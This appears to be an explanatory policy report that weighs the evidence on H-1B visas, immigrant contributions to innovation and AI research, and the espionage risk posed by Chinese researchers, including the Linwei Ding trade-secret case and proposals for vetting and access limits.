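Hiring of young programmers has weakened. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but found tentative signs of slower hiring among workers aged 22 to 25. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain some of the drop.

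None of this shows that immigrants caused the decline, but it makes it harder to claim a general shortage of programmers. The H-1B cap also doesn't adjust to demand. Employers request so many more workers than the cap allows that they could cut hiring substantially and still fill it, and new H-1B workers would then take a larger share of the remaining jobs. This is a reason to be careful about expanding programs for graduates in general, but it has little bearing on researchers whom laboratories compete to hire.

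### What H-1B workers earn

Borjas produced the most influential recent estimate of H-1B pay. He was a senior economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers from March to December 2025 and worked on the $100,000 fee. In February 2026 he published a paper that matched the salaries on H-1B petitions with census data on American-born graduates. He found that H-1B workers earned 16% less than Americans of the same age, sex and education who did the same kind of work in the same place. At that gap, an employer would save nearly $100,000 on each worker over six years.

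Two critiques followed. Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, put the gap at about 5%. They found that H-1B workers aged 22 and 23 earned over 20% more than comparable Americans, and that H-1B workers began to earn less only at around age 34. Nearly 70% of the H-1B workers aged 33 or younger had come through student visas. Older ones more often came directly from abroad to work for outsourcing firms.

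Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, went further and estimated that H-1B workers earn about 6% more than comparable Americans. He objected that Borjas had compared new hires with Americans who had been with their employer for more than six years on average. He also noted that the petitions list only base salary, while the census figures include bonuses, shares and income from second jobs, which he put at more than 7% of base salary. Clemens received support from Coefficient Giving, which also funds IFP, so neither side of this dispute is entirely disinterested.

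Borjas revised the paper and still found a gap of 15.5%. In his reply, *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, he says that wages must be adjusted for inflation at the time workers receive them, and that other methods can wrongly halve the gap. He calculates that the difference in time with an employer accounts for only about three points, which would leave a gap of 12.6%. He also shows that second jobs barely affect the gap, but his list of revisions does not address bonuses or shares. Subtracting Clemens's 7% for these would leave a gap of five or six points. This rough estimate mixes two methods, but it suggests that NumbersUSA, which campaigns for lower immigration, overstates the result when it says the revised finding "has withstood two published critiques" (Jenkins, in *The H-1B Wage Gap*).

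For AI, the pay gaps at individual employers matter more than the average gap. Even by the method that finds a large overall gap, Google, IBM and Tesla pay new H-1B workers about as much as comparable Americans, and Meta pays them more. Wipro and Tech Mahindra, two Indian outsourcing companies, pay them roughly a third less. The underpayment argument is therefore fairly strong against outsourcing firms but weak against the companies that hire top AI researchers.

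### Immigrants' share of innovation

Expansionists often say that immigrants account for about a third of American innovation. The figure comes from *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (Bernstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2022), which linked patents to address histories and identified immigrants by the age at which they received a Social Security number. Immigrants who came at age 20 or later made up 16% of inventors and produced 23% of patents between 1990 and 2016.

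To measure how much inventors help their coauthors, the economists studied what happened to the coauthors of inventors who died young. The coauthors' output fell by about 16% after an immigrant died and 9% after an American-born inventor died, compared with similar inventors who had not lost a coauthor. From this they calculated that immigrants are responsible for 32% of innovation since 1990, more than half of it through their effect on American-born coauthors. American-born inventors also helped immigrants, so the calculation credits Americans with some of the immigrants' own patents.

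Accounts of this study differ because the estimate has changed. An older draft by Bernstein and his coauthors gave 30% since 1976, and a later version gave 36%. In his testimony, Neufeld combined the current estimate of 32% with the old starting date of 1976. Five months earlier, one of the coauthors had described the figure as covering the period since 1990 (Kermani and McQuade 2025, in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*).

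The evidence from inventors' deaths is fairly convincing about collaboration. It does not mean that American innovation would have been 32% lower without immigrants, since Americans would have filled some of their jobs. The study covers immigrant inventors who came on any visa or none, so it does not estimate what H-1B workers contribute. It is more relevant to AI than studies of average programmers are, because inventors, like AI researchers, are a select group who work in small teams. But much of the best AI research is never patented, and the study's data end before the current AI boom.

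Kermani and McQuade also describe a study of startups they carried out with Zhao Jin. After three years, companies founded by immigrants and Americans together had 23% more employees than those founded by Americans alone. Able founders may find each other, which could explain the gap, so the economists used year-to-year changes in the mix of students on founders' degree courses, which affect whom an American happens to meet. With this method, the estimated size advantage rose to 44%. This is better evidence than a count of immigrant founders, though it covers startups in general rather than AI startups specifically.

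### Two lotteries, two answers

The H-1B lottery gives economists a natural experiment, because chance decides which companies get the workers they asked for. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2014), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, studied the 2005 and 2006 lotteries. They found that each additional H-1B worker displaced about 1.5 others at the same company, so its total staff shrank. The extra workers had at most a modest effect on patents.

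*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) reached a different answer using data from the much larger 2007 lottery. Each win added 0.83 workers to a company's staff. About 0.3 of these were immigrants with degrees and 0.1 were Americans with degrees, while most of the rest had no degree. The figure for American graduates was too small to distinguish from zero, but the data rule out large job losses for them. Companies whose applications all won were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to survive than those whose applications all lost.

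The difference is probably mainly due to which companies were in each lottery. In 2005 and 2006 the government took applications in order until the cap filled, and drew lots only among those that arrived on the last day. Most companies in those draws already had H-1B workers approved that season, and in the regular lottery of 2005 the average was about 19. So Doran and his coauthors mostly measured the effect of one more worker at a company that already had some. In 2007 applications exceeded the cap immediately, so all regular applicants entered the lottery, and many companies that lost got no new H-1B workers.

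The studies' findings on American workers also differ less than their headline numbers. Doran and colleagues had no data on where workers were born, but when they estimated it, the people displaced appeared to be mainly other immigrants. Mahajan and colleagues checked their result against the 2020 lottery and again found no significant loss of American jobs. In 2007, however, they found that young American graduates who had been at a winning company for some time saw their pay fall by 5% and were more likely to leave. Newer colleagues of the same age gained 4% to 5%.

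Neither study measures the program's effect on the whole labor market, because each compares companies that won with companies that lost and leaves out Americans who work elsewhere. Neither covers AI separately. But in the 2007 data, high-wage and highly productive companies grew most after winning, and they hired more Americans. An AI laboratory is more like these companies than like an outsourcing firm, so their results probably apply to it better than the average does.

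### American wages and jobs abroad

John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales modeled the whole market during the technology boom from 1994 to 2001. They estimated that without immigration the wages of American computer scientists would have been 2.6% to 5.1% higher in 2001, and that 6.1% to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. This is the best support for the claim that immigration discourages Americans from computing. In the same model, workers whose jobs complement computing gain from immigration, as do consumers, through cheaper technology. The model describes a large inflow of programmers 25 years ago, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a few hundred more AI researchers.

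An employer that cannot get a visa for a foreign worker may move the work abroad instead of hiring an American. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, found that multinational companies hired about 0.4 people abroad for each H-1B worker they could not get, mostly in Canada, India and China. The most international companies hired about 0.9. AI laboratories already have research offices in London and Zurich, and their work is easy to move, so the higher figure may be more accurate for them, though it would be much too high for a hospital or a small American company.

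### Congress and the voters

Most Americans favor skilled immigration in principle, but that does not show that they support the present H-1B program. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 78% supported encouraging highly skilled people to immigrate and work in the United States. The question did not mention the H-1B, a number of visas or the possibility that an employer might replace American staff, so a voter could answer yes and still want to abolish the visa.

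In Congress, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, is a lead sponsor of two bills that together closely resemble IEEE-USA's position. He and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsor the H-1B and L-1 Visa Reform Act, which would make all H-1B employers seek Americans first and stop companies with 50 or more employees from hiring more H-1B workers if over half their staff are on such visas. He and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, sponsor the Keep STEM Talent Act, which would exempt foreign graduates from the green card limits if they have an advanced STEM degree from an American university and a job offer. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a physicist, is the lead sponsor of the House version.

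Other Republicans want much tighter limits. Banks's American Tech Workforce Act, the bill that FAIR supports, would raise the $60,000 threshold to $150,000. In February 2026 Representative Greg Steube of Florida introduced the EXILE Act, which would end the H-1B. Fox News reported in July that Moore saw growing support for abolishing it among his Republican colleagues.

None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced. Durbin and Grassley first introduced their H-1B bill in 2007, and it has failed in every Congress since. Durbin did not run in the November 2026 midterms and is leaving the Senate, so both of his bills need a new lead Democrat. Grassley and Banks were not up for election and will remain. Trump, who has taken both sides of the argument, can veto whatever the new Congress passes.

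## Chinese researchers and the risk of espionage

Most opponents of the H-1B would still admit the world's best AI researchers. Security hawks worry most about those same researchers when they come from China, because they have the most knowledge to take back there. But China is also one of the largest sources of American AI talent, so a rule strict enough to keep out every spy would also exclude many of the people who build American AI. When Meta announced the staff of a new "superintelligence" laboratory in June 2025, a leaked list described half of them as being from China, according to The Economist.

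### What the hawks fear

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has made the fullest case that Chinese researchers pose an espionage risk. In March 2025 its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, wrote to six universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, that the student visa system had become "a Trojan horse for Beijing." In the letter, which appears in the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Demands Transparency from Universities on National Security Risks* (2025), he argued that American universities serve as "training grounds for China's technological ascendance" because China places researchers in American laboratories to learn technologies with military uses, then pays them to come home.

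Five days earlier, Representative Riley Moore had introduced a bill to end all student visas for Chinese nationals. "It's time we turn off the spigot," he said in his office's *Congressman Moore Introduces Stop CCP VISAs Act* (2025). Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican who backed the bill, said that Chinese law forces the country's nationals to spy and that those who refuse put their families at risk. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 does require citizens to help with intelligence work. That doesn't mean the state asks every student to spy, but a student with parents in China has little protection if asked.

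Moore's office listed three cases. Prosecutors charged five students who had photographed a military exercise in Michigan. Courts convicted a student who flew a drone over a naval shipyard and a former student whom Beijing had told to recruit spies. These cases are serious, but none took place in an AI laboratory, and they involve seven people, while Moore counts nearly 300,000 Chinese students.

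The committee followed up in September 2025 with a report, *From Ph.D. to PLA*, on students from Chinese universities with ties to the military. It recommended that the State Department restrict visas for Chinese nationals, according to the Daily Trojan's *House committee recommends stricter restrictions for Chinese national students*. The committee also found that at one university, Chinese nationals made up more than 20% of doctoral students but paid only 0.2% of tuition revenue, Fox News reported. It objected that taxpayers were funding these students. The finding fits poorly with Moolenaar's letter, which had accused universities of admitting Chinese students for their tuition. A university that pays its doctoral students presumably admits them because it wants their research.

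### From the China Initiative to 600,000 students

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the transfer of technology to China. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, 88% of them of Chinese ancestry, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026), a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy. Only 19 of the cases included a charge of espionage or theft of intellectual property, and about a third had produced convictions by 2021.

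In many of the other cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, stood trial on charges of concealing ties to a university in Beijing. The jury deadlocked, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped similar charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. The department ended the program a month later, acknowledging concerns that it had created a "harmful perception" of bias. The small share of cases about espionage is better evidence that the program had strayed from its purpose than the number of defendants of Chinese descent, since a program aimed at China would probably have led to charges against many such people anyway.

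Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020 and Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have links to institutions that support China's strategy of using civilian technology for its military.

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump said Chinese students were welcome, as part of a trade truce with Beijing. In August he said, "We are going to allow it. It's very important — 600,000 students." Simon's figures imply that about 266,000 Chinese students were in the country in 2024/25, down from a peak of 372,000 in 2019, so Trump seemed to be promising to double the number. The White House said he meant two years' worth of visas and no change in policy.

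Congress has not enacted a ban either. AIP's bill tracker lists Moore's bill only as introduced, so it will lapse when this Congress ends. All its sponsors are Republicans, and Democrats won the November midterms, so the next Congress looks unlikely to revive it.

In late 2026, Chinese students face the 2020 restriction, the discretion of consular officers, and the same new limits and proposed fees as other foreigners. Lawmakers have also had some effect without passing a law. The Economist reported that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked the university to document researchers' ties to China.

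### Who stays and who goes home

Simon accepts that China benefits from American universities but argues that the United States benefits more. Chinese doctoral students staff American laboratories and help teach undergraduates, most stay, and even those who leave first spend years producing American research. He concludes that broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China. He describes the American gains in detail but never estimates the Chinese ones, so his comparison rests largely on judgment.

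His best evidence is federal data showing that 83% of the Chinese students who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Moolenaar's letter instead cites a Harvard study in which only 25% of Chinese graduate students planned to settle in the West. The federal figure is more useful for AI research because it measures what people with doctorates did, while the Harvard figure measures the intentions of graduate students in general.

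*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), a Carnegie study, supports the same conclusion. It found that 87 of 100 Chinese researchers were still at American institutions after six years. Of those 87, 41 now work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are still completing doctorates or postdoctoral work. Of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, two, including Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang, founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

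The Economist's figures look less reassuring. Among Chinese authors at NeurIPS with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

Both findings can be true because they describe different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who were already at American institutions in 2019. Many have since built careers and families that would be hard to move. The Economist compared everyone who published in 2019 with everyone who published in 2025, and the later group includes many who finished their degrees after 2019.

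By a rough calculation, if a tenth of the Chinese researchers who were abroad in 2019 later went home, as in Carnegie's sample, the share who had returned would have risen from 12% to about 21%, even with new graduates returning at the same rate as before. The most likely explanation for the rest of the rise is that recent graduates go home more often. The Economist's figure may exaggerate the trend, because it includes people with degrees from countries other than the United States and leaves out those who joined American companies that publish little.

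More Chinese researchers are also staying in China. The share of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China who had remained there rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Closing American universities to Chinese students would not have prevented DeepSeek from developing its R1 model, released in January 2025, because none of the model's core contributors had a foreign degree.

Suspicion has probably pushed some researchers out of the United States. Simon cites research finding that departures of China-born scientists in all fields rose by about 75% after 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. In a 2021 survey, 42% of academics of Chinese descent said they felt the government had racially profiled them. The China Initiative can't account for the whole increase in departures, because job prospects in China improved and the pandemic began during the same years.

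In his own letter, Moolenaar faults universities for "failing to retain these skilled individuals." If the harm comes from researchers going home, offering them green cards would address it at least as directly as refusing them visas. But green cards would not stop a researcher who stays in California from sending secrets to China.

### The theft of Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding did much of what the hawks fear. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* identifies him as a Chinese national. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and from May 2022 he spent about a year uploading confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese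 startup* (2026).

While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, as described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

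In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to its officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

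The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities. Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

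The case is strong evidence that one employee can steal valuable AI technology, but it does not show that the Chinese government directed him. That distinction is very important in criminal law but less so in a technological race, because a Chinese company can use stolen designs whether or not an official asked for them. One conviction also does not show how common such thefts are, since companies may keep quiet about those they discover and undetected thefts cannot be counted.

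### When showing a file counts as an export

American law already limits what some foreign employees may see. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An employer may therefore need a government license before showing certain chip designs to an engineer on an H-1B visa or OPT. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, Upadhyay (2026) warns technology companies that they often overlook this rule.

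The rule does not apply to green card holders. A Chinese engineer may need a license until her green card arrives, although her loyalties and her family in China stay the same. The green card backlog therefore also determines how long employers must treat Chinese staff as a risk.

The rule also covers only technology that the government controls. A Biden administration regulation from January 2025 would have added the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation.

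On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five senators wrote that the department's concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards. The department lifted the order on June 30.

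The episode gives an idea of what a nationality rule would involve, although it was not a response to espionage. Such a rule would also reach well beyond the laboratories. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company with a controlled model inside its own software could make a deemed export whenever a foreign employee used it.

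### Banning Chinese nationals or checking everyone

In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley sent nine AI companies a letter asking how many Chinese nationals they employ, how many of those employees have access to model weights, and which jobs Chinese nationals may not hold. The letter, included in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), set a May 26 deadline for answers, which the companies do not appear to have published.

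They have said more about security in general. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which staff could see its most sensitive work and added fingerprint checks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind." Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House has told agencies to help protect AI but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it has for quantum technology.

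A ban on Chinese nationals would have kept Ding out of Google. Its supporters also have a serious argument against relying on background checks. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese citizens from its national laboratories because China's security laws and its pressure on people abroad make vetting insufficient, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). Even an honest researcher with a clean record might give in to pressure if Chinese police visited her parents.

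But the same pressure works on people whom a ban would not cover. Banks and Grassley cite a report that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that those with family or money on the mainland are especially vulnerable. Many of them are American citizens. A ban would also miss hackers and people of other nationalities who sell secrets for money. It would not prevent "distillation," in which a company covertly uses an American model to improve its own, because that requires no employee inside the laboratory.

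Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose vetting people according to risk so that laboratories can keep recruiting abroad. Simon would likewise examine the project as well as the person and treat nationality as only one factor. Vetting at hiring would probably have missed Ding, since the thefts prosecutors proved began three years after he joined. Limits on copying and alerts when someone uploads confidential files could have stopped him early, and they would work equally well against an American.

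Even good access limits cannot protect what researchers remember. Someone who helped train a frontier model can resign, move to Beijing and use that experience to avoid many mistakes there, without taking any files. Keeping Chinese nationals out of the most sensitive jobs would reduce that risk, but the laboratory would also lose their work.

Universities can do even less about what students learn lawfully. A ban on Chinese students would have kept out Yang, along with most of the researchers in Carnegie's sample who stayed in the United States.
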